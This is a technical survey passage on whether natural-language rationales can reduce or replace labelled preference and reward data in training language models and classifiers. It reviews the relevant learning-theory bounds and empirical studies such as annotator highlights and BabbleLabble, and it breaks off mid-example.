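# Natural-language rationales as a substitute for labelled reward and preference data

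## Labels, preferences and rationales, and what substitution means

A natural-language rationale is a text that gives the reason for a judgement, such as why one answer is better than another or why a film review counts as negative. Machine learning researchers use rationales to train models, sometimes alongside labels and sometimes in their place. A label is a short judgement on one item, such as a class, a score, or a choice between two responses. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to predict text, and then train them further to behave as people want. This later training has relied mainly on labels, often many thousands of them, and labels from experts are slow and expensive to collect. A written reason takes longer to produce than a label, but it may replace several labels, depending on what information a label supplies.

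### How labels train a model

The simplest case is supervised classification. A person marks each example with a class, such as "spam" or "not spam". The model outputs a probability for each class, and training adjusts its weights so that the class the person chose becomes more probable. Over thousands of examples, the model comes to rely on the input features that best predict the labels, which may not be the features the person had in mind.

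Chatbot responses don't fall into a fixed list of classes, so developers turned to comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early assistant built on GPT-3. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate example responses written by about 40 contractors, using some 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for quality. It then trained the assistant to score well on that number, using 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

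Going from comparisons to a number requires an assumption about how people choose. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Only the difference matters. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable.

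The model in training, called the policy, then learns by reinforcement. It produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from the starting model's. They need the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and training a policy to score well tends to move its outputs away from such text.

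In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements at the required scale would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of humans to label 100,000 comparisons, then fitted other reward models to those labels. As the policy was optimised against a fitted model, its quality, as scored by the large model, first rose and then fell. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the fitted model's score still rises while true quality falls. Using more comparisons delayed over-optimisation, although models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance.

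Extra comparisons also bring sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as annotator and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this rule closely. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

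Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

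$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y^{+}) - h(y^{-})\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the preferred response, $y^{-}$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_0$ the starting model, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Minimising the loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning step, but it still trains on the same preference pairs.

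### One bit, and no reason attached

A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) begin their case for text with this limit, arguing that a one-bit verdict on each of the model's attempts gives almost no information about what went wrong or how to fix it.

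In practice a binary label usually supplies less than one bit. If an observer could have predicted the choice with 90% confidence, the label adds about 0.47 bits. Disagreement between people lowers the figure further. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. On pairs where either response was equally likely to win, that rate means one labeller's choice supplies only about 0.15 bits about another's. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from others. A score from 0 to 100 could in principle carry 6.7 bits, so the one-bit limit applies to binary labels and not to every scalar reward. However, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that people calibrate scores poorly and find them harder to give than comparisons.

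The signal's ambiguity matters more than its small size. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year people first landed on the Moon. Response A is just "1969". Response B is a friendly paragraph about the Apollo programme that gives the year as 1968. The labeller picks A, which is shorter, more accurate and colder in tone. From the label alone, any of these could be the reason.

For example, suppose a small reward model scores answers by adding up three weighted features, length, accuracy and warmth. Answer A is preferred to answer B and differs from it by −1, +1 and −1 on those features. If all the weights start at zero, one training step of size one on the Bradley-Terry loss changes them to −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, so the model rewards brevity and coldness exactly as much as accuracy. When a long, warm, correct answer is then compared with a short, cold, wrong one, and they differ by +1 on each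 feature, the model gives the wrong answer a 62% chance of being preferred.

Real responses differ in far more than three ways. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, put the number in the thousands and point out that the standard Bradley-Terry model treats every difference as an equally plausible cause of the choice. People don't interpret choices that way. Nobody supposes that a student picked Brown University over Penn State because B comes before P. A blanket rule about length won't help either, because a long answer can be preferred for its completeness and a short one, in another comparison, for its concision, as Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*.

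Comparisons also don't record how much better the winner is. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which evaluators always value one kind of action at 1. They value another kind at 10 on 40% of examples and, because they overlook its merits, at 0 on the rest. The first wins most comparisons, though the second averages 4.

Labels alone can still teach a model the right answer. A pair that differed only in accuracy would settle the Moon example, and a large, varied dataset contains many pairs that separate such features. The one-bit argument is about how many labels it takes to convey each piece of information. A labeller who adds "B has the wrong year" identifies accuracy directly, provided that this was the real reason and that training can turn the sentence into the right change of weights. How many labels such a sentence could save is partly a mathematical question, and there are formal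 results on it.

### Kinds of text

The proposal predates today's chatbots. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggested translating what users say into the rigid format that a reward model learns from, which would let people give feedback much more efficiently. They also hoped that language would help reward models generalise in ways people could predict. They offered this as a research direction, without an experiment. Current models read ordinary prose without a translation step, so the difficulty now is deciding how training should use the text. Casper and colleagues still counted imprecise speech and cultural differences in language use among the obstacles.

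Language feedback refers to three kinds of text. A *rationale* explains a judgement on a particular item: "A is better, because B is friendly but has the wrong year." A *critique* identifies what is right or wrong in one output, without needing a comparison: "The year is wrong; the landing was in 1969." *Written principles* are general, such as "put accuracy before friendliness", and a list of such criteria for grading is a rubric. Rationales and critiques have to be written for every item, while a principle is written once but the model has to work out how it applies to each case. One kind can also be turned into another. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), a strong model wrote rubrics from about ten graded examples at a time.

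A demonstration is an example of the desired output for the model to imitate. Song and colleagues place text feedback between demonstrations and scalar rewards, as more informative than a number and easier to produce than a full solution. Text feedback can also contain a demonstration, as when a critique includes the corrected answer. If an experiment trains on those corrections, its gains may come more from imitation than from the reasons.

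A model's own reasoning before it answers differs from a rationale for a judgement because it is part of producing the output and need not involve an outside judge. A generative reward model combines the two. It writes a critique before giving its verdict, so the same text explains the judgement and helps produce it.

It also matters who wrote the reason. Just and colleagues prompted an off-the-shelf language model to explain preferences already present in a dataset. This avoids the cost of collecting explanations from people and may well help training, but the person who made the choice contributed only the original label, and the model's explanation could differ from that person's actual reason.

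### Adding, reducing, replacing

Papers on this subject make three claims that need different evidence.

*Text adds to labels* means that a model trained on labels plus reasons outperforms one trained on the same labels alone. Because both models use the same labels, this result doesn't by itself show that adding reasons reduces the number of labels needed.

*Text reduces the number of labels* means that a smaller labelled set with text performs as well as a larger one without it. For example, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method matched PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, at summarisation with 20% of the samples. Just and colleagues report needing as little as a third of the labelled data that DPO needs. Their training loss still contains the DPO term, so every example they do use needs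 a label.

The strongest claim is that *text replaces labels*. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) presents a method in which a model learns to generate responses conditioned on feedback text, then trains further while conditioned on positive feedback. The method uses no numerical scores, but someone or something still has to decide which feedback is positive, and a comment such as "B has the wrong year" already contains a verdict on B. Replacement in this sense means that nobody collects a separate label. Checks made during training can also require labels. In their experiments with prompted graders, Ye and Benton spent most of their budget of expert judgements on watching for over-optimisation and choosing between candidate reward models. A count of the labels used should include those judgements.

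The natural measure of a claimed reduction in labels is the *label saving*, the factor by which a method reduces the number of labelled items needed to match the performance of the fully labelled baseline, which is the same model trained on the whole set. This factor depends heavily on how closely the method must match the baseline. Under the square-root-of-log rule of Aouad and colleagues, accepting a 10% smaller gain would cut the comparisons needed from 100,000 to about 11,000, a ninefold reduction without any text. Getting "close" to the baseline with a ninth of the labels may therefore be no evidence that the text helped, so the comparison needs a second baseline trained on the same small set of labels without reasons.

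The number of trials also matters. *LILO* (2025) describes a system that searches for good designs using a decision-maker's written comments. With one message per trial, the system matched or beat methods that received several labels, but the label-based methods caught up as trials accumulated.

When a method falls short of the baseline, researchers often report the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{start}}{\text{fully labelled baseline} - \text{start}}$$

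*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ratio for strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, using the weak model's performance as the starting point, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps that definition. In work on text feedback, the starting point is usually the policy before training. In Ye and Benton's story-writing task, full training on expert scores added 39 points out of 100, so recovering 80% of the gap means a gain of about 31. The size of the gap depends partly on when training stops. Longer training made their model's outputs lose their variety, and they set the stopping point by hand. Stopping earlier would have lowered the ceiling and raised every percentage measured against it.

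Neither measure includes the annotator's time. Suppose a hypothetical project needs 12,000 labels at one minute each, or 200 hours. If 4,000 labels with written reasons produce an equally good model, the project needs only a third as many labels. But if each label with its reason takes four minutes, the work takes about 267 hours, and at $30 an hour the cost rises from $6,000 to $8,000.

Rationales save time only if they cut the number of items by a factor greater than the ratio of the times per item, which here is four, so the project would break even at 3,000 items. If each rationale took three minutes, in line with the threefold ratio that *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites for language feedback against preference choices, the two methods would take the same time. Rationales save more time when most of the work is reading. A specialist who needs half an hour to assess a research plan may need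 only three more minutes to write down what is wrong with it, and a threefold reduction in labels would then cut the hours by almost two-thirds.

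## Mathematical results on how many labels a rationale can save

Labels alone can separate accuracy from length only through pairs in which the two conflict. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 99% of pairs, it takes 100 pairs on average to find one in which they conflict, whereas a labeller who writes "more accurate" beside the choice gives the reason in a single pair. Learning theorists use the term sample complexity for the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error. Several recent papers derive it for learners that receive text as well as labels, or text instead of a reward.

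### What a reason adds to a label

In the standard theory, a learner chooses among a class of candidate rules, called hypotheses, one of which is correct. To bring its error rate down to $\varepsilon$, the learner needs about $d/\varepsilon$ labelled examples, where $d$ measures the size of the class. For a finite class, $d$ is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The factor of $1/\varepsilon$ arises because a rule with a low error rate rarely conflicts with the labels. For example, a rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs conflicts with them about once in a hundred examples.

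*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) extends this setup to include a chain of thought (CoT), the written steps that lead to an answer. Each hypothesis now maps an input to both an answer and a chain of thought. The learner sees both during training, but only errors in the answer count at test time. The paper's intended application is multi-step reasoning, such as comparing two decimals digit by digit. But its definitions require only that one rule produce both the answer and the text, so they also fit a labeller who compares two responses, picks one and writes down why.

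The central quantity is the chain-of-thought information. For the true rule $h_\star$ and a rival $h$, it is

$$I(h_\star,h) = -\log P\big[\,h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same answer and the same text}\,\big],$$

where the probability is over random inputs. For an error level $\varepsilon$, $I(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest value of $I(h_\star,h)$ among all rivals whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. It therefore describes the bad rule that is hardest to detect. If that rule reproduces both answer and text on about 61% of inputs, then $I(\varepsilon)$ is 0.5, using natural logarithms.

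The sample complexity follows in two steps. A given bad rule agrees with all of $m$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-mI(\varepsilon)}$. Multiplying by the number of hypotheses, $|H|$, bounds the chance that any bad rule survives. Setting this bound equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ gives

$$m = \frac{\log|H| + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}.$$

With labels alone, the denominator would be $\varepsilon$. For a million hypotheses, whose logarithm is 13.8, and a target error of 1%, labels alone require roughly 1,380 examples if we leave out the confidence term $\log(1/\delta)$. If the reasons raise $I$ to 0.5, the number falls to 28. Requiring 95% confidence raises the two figures to about 1,680 and 34, but the ratio stays at 50, so one explained example replaces 50 bare labels in this case. Each explained example still needs a label, so the reasons reduce the number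 of labels required but don't eliminate the need for them.

The ratio $I/\varepsilon$ varies greatly between problems. If every text spelled out the complete rule, $I$ would be infinite and one example would be enough. If each text contained the rule's answers to $T$ independent questions, an explained example would be worth about $T$ labels, because those answers are themselves labels.

Altabaa and colleagues computed the ratio for two artificial problems. The first used finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, moving between a few internal states, and then accept or reject it. The label was the verdict and the text was the list of states visited. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that the text would cut the number of examples needed to reach zero error by a factor of about 600. Across 500 simulated trials, the saving was between 100-fold and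 1,000-fold. Revealing only the first part of the list kept most of the benefit. In the second problem, a rule repeatedly computed a new bit from the previous eight, and the text showed all 16 steps. The theory predicted a sixfold saving, and the simulation gave about fivefold. In both problems the text was error-free and the learner could check every hypothesis, so the match is better evidence for the formula than for how much a language model would gain.

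The paper also proves lower bounds, since a formula for how many examples suffice does not rule out a better learner that needs fewer. With fewer than $\log(1/\delta)/I(\varepsilon)$ examples, there is a probability of at least $\delta$ that some rule with an error of $\varepsilon$ or more still fits everything the learner has received. A second lower bound accounts for the size of the class and for noise in the text, such as annotators' mistakes.

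The reduction from $d/\varepsilon$ to $d/I$ is more complicated for infinite classes, where $d$ becomes a VC dimension. For yes-or-no rules, this is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. With text, the relevant dimension measures the rules' joint behaviour on answers and text, and it may differ from the dimension for answers alone. If it does, the saving is no longer simply a factor of $I/\varepsilon$.

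### When the reasoning is long

A rationale can be a phrase or several pages of working. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) study how the number of training examples needed depends on this length in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. They use a model introduced by Joshi and colleagues in 2025, in which an unknown rule adds one symbol to a string based on the symbols already there. Applying the rule $T$ times produces a chain of reasoning whose last symbol is the answer. One learner receives the whole chain for each training input, and another receives only the answer.

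When the learner sees the whole chain, the number of examples it needs does not depend on $T$, whereas earlier work had not ruled out logarithmic growth. The proof uses the fact that a chain of $T$ symbols contains $T$ ordinary labelled examples, each pairing the string so far with the next symbol. Hanneke and colleagues then show that a small subset of the original chains, whose size doesn't depend on $T$, is enough to reconstruct a rule that fits all the chains.

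When the learner sees only final answers, for essentially every growth rate between constant and proportional to $T$, there is a class of rules whose sample complexity grows at that rate. In a simple example of proportional growth, each rule has a secret infinite sequence of zeros and ones. The rule adds the next digit to any string that matches the start of the sequence, and adds a zero to any other string. Suppose the secret sequence starts with $T$ zeros, and consider the prompts "0", "00", up to $T$ zeros. After $T$ steps, the answers to these prompts are the secret digits in positions $T+1$ to $2T$, which can be anything, so knowing some of the answers doesn't help with the others. But the full chain for the longest prompt contains all $T$ of these digits.

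The theorem shows that for some tasks the saving grows without limit as the reasoning gets longer, but not that such tasks are common. The result also includes classes for which a label-only learner needs no more labels as the reasoning gets longer, so a full chain brings no saving of this kind. The bound keeps the $1/\varepsilon$ dependence that Altabaa and colleagues improve on, and its constant can be exponential in the VC dimension, though Hanneke and colleagues obtain the best possible form for linear rules.

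Their assumptions do not closely match chatbot training. They require a finite alphabet, which real models have, and a finite VC dimension for the class of rules that pick the next symbol. Without the second condition, the theory fails. They construct a class that needs no training examples when $T$ is even but cannot be learned when $T$ is odd, even from full chains. They also assume one correct answer per input, which suits yes-or-no questions, but a theorem may have many valid proofs, and a request for advice has many good replies. The learner also receives every step of the computation, whereas a labeller's one-sentence reason at best summarises it.

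### Learning when the reward is hidden

In both of these theories, the learner receives a label along with the text. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to replacing labels with text. Its learner tries an action, such as proposing a solution, and receives written feedback. Each action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never observes it. The learner succeeds if it keeps its regret low, meaning the total reward it loses by not taking the best action every time.

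A learner can't infer reward from feedback if the two are unrelated, so the paper connects them through hypotheses. A hypothesis is a text that describes the situation fully enough to determine both the reward and the feedback for every action. For a film recommender, it might describe the user's tastes. The learner must be able to work out each action's reward from any hypothesis. It also needs a *hypothesis verifier*, a function that takes an action, the feedback on it and a hypothesis, and returns zero if the three are consistent and a penalty if they aren't.

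The verifier checks whether feedback is consistent with a hypothesis, not whether an action was good. In the paper's example, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner guesses heads. The feedback "match" rules out only the hypothesis that the probability is 0. A comment that the coin seems to favour tails would carry more information, and a suitable verifier could use it.

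The last assumption is that feedback is *unbiased*, meaning that when a hypothesis generates the feedback, no other hypothesis has a lower average penalty. Individual comments may be noisy, but they mustn't systematically favour a wrong description of the world. The theory allows for small errors in the verifier and in the reward calculation.

To measure how hard such a problem is, Xu and colleagues define the *transfer eluder dimension*. Take some past actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and a new action $a$. The new action depends on the past ones, at precision $\varepsilon$, if every pair of hypotheses $\eta,\eta'$ satisfies

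$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\eta'}\big[\ell(a_i,O,\eta)\big]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\varepsilon^2 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; |r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $\ell$ is the verifier's penalty, $O$ is feedback generated under $\eta'$, $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}$ is the lowest achievable average penalty and $r$ is the reward. A new action depends on earlier ones if any two hypotheses that the feedback so far can't separate give it nearly the same reward. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which none depends on those before it, where the precision can be $\varepsilon$ or coarser. Roughly, it counts how many times in a row the learner can still be wrong about the reward of a new action.

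The paper works this out for a problem with $L$ reasoning steps, each with $\lvert S\rvert$ options, where an attempt earns a reward of 1 only if every step is right. The orders of magnitude below are for five steps with ten options each.

| Feedback on each attempt | Order of the dimension | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole attempt is correct (reward) | $\lvert S\rvert^{L}$ | 100,000 |
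| Which step is the first wrong one | $\lvert S\rvert\,L$ | 50 |
| The correction for the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The full correct solution | 1 | 1 |

A learner that is told only whether its whole attempt is correct may have to try every combination of options. If it is also told where the first error is, it can work through the steps in order, trying at most ten options for each. If it is given the correction too, it doesn't need to search within a step.

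The fall from 100,000 to 50 is exponential in the number of steps, but it doesn't require feedback in prose. The feedback is the position of the first error, which has six possible values, counting "none", and so carries at most 2.6 bits. A numerical score that counted the correct steps before the first error would carry the same information. The gain in this row comes from marking steps separately, which people can do in words or numbers. The further fall from 50 to 5 comes from corrections, which are small demonstrations.

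A more general result compares text with reward directly. Xu and colleagues call feedback *discriminative* if, whenever two hypotheses predict different rewards for an action, the feedback on that action lets the verifier tell them apart to a corresponding degree. For such feedback, and with the penalty suitably scaled, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from observed rewards. In this sense, learning from the text is no harder than learning from the reward. Intuitively, a learner that can recover the score from a comment loses nothing by getting the comment instead. However, the result concerns numerical rewards, while most chatbot training starts from preference pairs, which Xu and colleagues treat as another form of feedback that isn't discriminative.

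They also give an algorithm, HELiX, short for Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration. At each round it keeps the hypotheses that remain approximately consistent with all feedback so far. If some action is best under every one of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it picks the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and acts on it, which either pays off or produces feedback that helps eliminate the hypothesis. After $T$ rounds the regret is at most of order

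$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{\dim_{TE}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors in $T$. Here $N$ measures the number of meaningfully different hypotheses and $\dim_{TE}$ is the transfer eluder dimension. The average regret per round goes to zero, so the learner does eventually find good actions without ever observing a reward.

HELiX may learn slowly. Standard algorithms that observe rewards have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, so halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds. Under the general bound for HELiX, it takes sixteen times as many. Xu and colleagues recover the $\sqrt{T}$ rate when the verifier's penalty has more structure, for example when it is a squared error. "No harder than reward" therefore refers to the dimension, and the guaranteed speed also depends on the verifier.

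In an approximate version of HELiX, a language model proposes several hypotheses and rates actions under each. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this method collected more reward in text-based Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did when it reasoned once and acted. Both methods received the written feedback, so the experiment compares ways of using text and doesn't measure how many labels the text saved.

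A small transfer eluder dimension guarantees that learning is feasible, but learning can be easy even when the dimension is large. In the paper's counterexample, the feedback names the best action, and the rewards of the other actions could be anything. The feedback never reveals those other rewards, so the dimension is infinite, yet the learner needs only one round. This happens because the dimension tracks how well the learner can predict rewards, and acting well can require much less. So there is no matching lower bound like the one Altabaa and colleagues prove for chain-of-thought information. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can compute the dimension for a real language model.

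### A bound for preferences with rationales

The theorem closest in subject to chatbot training is by Just and colleagues, who added machine-written rationales to preference pairs. Let $S$ be a prompt with two responses, $Z$ the preference and $R$ the rationale. The theorem compares a model that predicts $Z$ from $S$ and $R$ with one that predicts $Z$ from $S$ alone. For $n$ training examples, the bounds on their generalisation gaps are

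$$\text{with rationale: } \sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z)+\delta+\eta_1\big)}, \qquad \text{without: } \sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta';Z)+I(\theta';S\mid Z)\big)} .$$

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the two models' parameters, $\sigma$ describes how widely the loss varies, and $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. $\eta_1$ is an upper bound on $H(R\mid Z)$, the uncertainty that remains about the rationale once the preference is known. $\delta$ is an upper bound on what the first model memorises about the prompts and responses beyond what the preference and the rationale already contain. If $\delta+\eta_1$ is smaller than $I(\theta';S\mid Z)$, the model trained with rationales has a smaller bound on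 its generalisation gap. The argument is that training with a good rationale reduces memorisation of incidental features of the responses.

The first model receives the rationale whenever it makes a prediction, which limits where the theorem applies. A deployed chatbot gets no explanation of which of two replies is better before it writes one, and a reward model scoring new responses gets none either. The theorem does apply to a grader that receives an expert's comment with each item, but that grader's task can be trivial because the comment may already contain the verdict.

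The theorem doesn't describe the method that Just and colleagues tested either. They add a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for writing the rationale, given the prompt and the ranked responses. The rationale is therefore an output of their model, whereas the theorem treats it as an input. Training a model to write reasons may well improve its other outputs, since the same weights produce both, and the paper's experiments provide evidence on this. But the setting of Altabaa and colleagues, in which the learner must reproduce the text, matches this method more closely.

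Even for a grader that does receive comments, the theorem gives only upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound on one gap doesn't prove that the gap itself is smaller. A small gap also doesn't imply a small error, since a model that always predicts the first response has almost no gap but is useless.

The term $\eta_1$ raises a deeper problem, because it penalises everything the rationale contains beyond the preference. Suppose a labeller gives one of eight equally common reasons, whichever response wins. Then $H(R\mid Z)$ is three bits. If the labeller only ever writes "the first is better" or "the second is better", $H(R\mid Z)$ is zero, so the bound is most favourable when the text merely repeats the label. Chain-of-thought information gives the opposite ranking, because a text that repeats the label adds nothing to it, while one that names the real reason can be worth many labels.

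The term also grows with the number of rationales, because the proof bounds what the trained parameters retain about all $n$ rationales together, and for independent items the uncertainty in $n$ rationales is $n$ times the uncertainty in one. At three bits per rationale, the term grows as fast as the $n$ it is divided by, so the bound stops shrinking as data accumulate. Just and colleagues only partly justify the condition on $\delta$, and leave a full justification to an analysis of particular training algorithms.

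A separate calculation measures how much a rationale reveals about a preference when the prompt and responses are already known. It reduces the rationale to a noisy second label that favours one response or the other, and leaves out the explanation. If the preference is otherwise a coin flip, a label that agrees with it 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information about it, and one that agrees half the time carries none.

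### When a reason is worth nothing

The useful results all assume that the text depends on the rule the learner is trying to find. In Altabaa and colleagues' analysis, if any way of producing text can go with any way of producing answers, some bad rule always matches the text perfectly, and the learner can rule it out only by its wrong answers. Chain-of-thought information then falls to its label-only value. A labeller who writes "clearer and more helpful" beside every choice, whatever the real reason, produces text of this kind. In the framework of Xu and colleagues, random feedback makes the transfer eluder dimension infinite, so the regret guarantee gives no useful bound. Some experiments suggest that nonsense text could help training in some way other than by carrying information, and neither result rules this out.

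False rationales can be worse than uninformative ones. If the hypothesis class contains the true rule, including the way it generates text, chain-of-thought information is never below $\varepsilon$ and rationales can't hurt, but otherwise they can. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class that can match every answer but never the text. A learner that looks for the hypothesis that best matches answers and text jointly then finds all hypotheses equally bad and learns nothing, although it would have learned a correct rule from labels alone.

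A more ordinary case works the same way. Suppose a labeller always picks the longer response but always writes "more accurate", and the two criteria agree on 60% of pairs. The learner considers two hypotheses, each of which picks by one criterion and names that criterion as its reason. It counts a joint error whenever a hypothesis gets the choice or the reason wrong. "Length" has a joint error on every pair because its reason is always wrong, while "accuracy" has one on only the 40% of pairs where its choice is wrong. A learner that minimises joint errors therefore settles on accuracy and gets 40% of the choices wrong, although one that ignored the reasons would get them all right. More data won't correct this, because the reasons are consistently false. Whether people misreport their reasons in this way is an empirical question.

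The language model that interprets the text in practice can also fail, because it may misread a comment or never propose the correct hypothesis. Altabaa and colleagues assume a learner that checks each hypothesis against the text exactly, and Xu and colleagues assume a verifier that is right on average. Xu and colleagues note mixed evidence on whether current models can propose plausible hypotheses from past observations.

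In the example of the labeller who misreports, the problem shows up in the choices, because the rule that fits the reasons gets 40% of the labels wrong. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that future methods could balance errors in the text against errors in the answers when the two conflict. A method that discards labels can't check the reasons this way, so it has to rely on them being true.

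## Experiments with classifiers trained on human explanations

Researchers compared explanations with labels as training data well before chatbots existed, using classifiers for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. These tasks have known answers, so a classifier's errors are easy to count.

### Highlighted evidence

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with 2,000 film reviews, half of them favourable. In 1,800 of these, one team member highlighted the phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, such as "the romance was enchanting", with an average of 8.55 phrases per review. A highlight is cruder than a written rationale because it identifies the evidence without explaining how it supports the label.

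Their classifier gave every word a weight and added the weights up. For each highlighted phrase, the team made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. If $x$ is the original review, $v$ the copy and $w$ the list of weights, training aimed to satisfy

$$y\,(w\cdot x - w\cdot v) \ge \mu,$$

where $y$ is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and $\mu$ is a margin. Deleting evidence must therefore make the classifier less sure of its answer. The two texts differ only in the deleted words, so the constraint acts directly on the weights of the words the annotator had in mind.

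With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, cutting errors by about a third. A classifier trained on 800 highlighted reviews reached 89.3%, so highlights at least halved the number of labels needed to match 1,600 reviews without highlights.

The saving in work was smaller. Of the four annotators the team timed, three took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to highlight and label as to label alone, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. If highlighting doubles the time, 800 highlighted reviews take as long as 1,600 plain ones, and the gain is 0.8 percentage points, or fewer than two reviews in a test set of 200. Highlighting only half of the 800 was more efficient. It gave 89.2% and would have taken about three-quarters of the time.

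*Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that machine-generated highlights helped as much as human ones, to its authors' surprise.

The gain shrank once classifiers started from pre-trained language models such as BERT, which learn from large amounts of ordinary text before training on any labels. *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization* (Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee, 2021) tested BERT on five tasks, including the film reviews, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases found). With 100 labels per class, training BERT to predict the highlights as well as the labels raised the average F1 from 61 to 62. When the model also labelled further text itself and trained on the results, the average reached 66. Training on the full set of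 labels gave 77 without highlights and 79 with them. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews later work of this kind and describes mixed results, with some studies finding no gain outside the training domain.

*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) used 128,649 pathology reports to train models that identify where a cancer began. Adding 99,125 rationales as extra training samples consistently helped less than adding more reports. Zaidan and colleagues similarly found in 2007 that classifiers trained only on phrases highlighted as rationales did worse than ones trained on whole reviews.

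### From sentences to labelling functions

In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) had annotators explain each label in a sentence, because a highlight can't express that a word is absent or that two names are close together. Their system, BabbleLabble, decides whether a text states a particular relation between two things it names, a task called relation extraction.

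One example is a news sentence about Joan Ridsdale, who received a €16,000 tax bill when her husband Gordon died. The annotator labels Joan and Gordon as spouses and explains that the phrase "her husband" is within three words of the second person. BabbleLabble then works in five steps.

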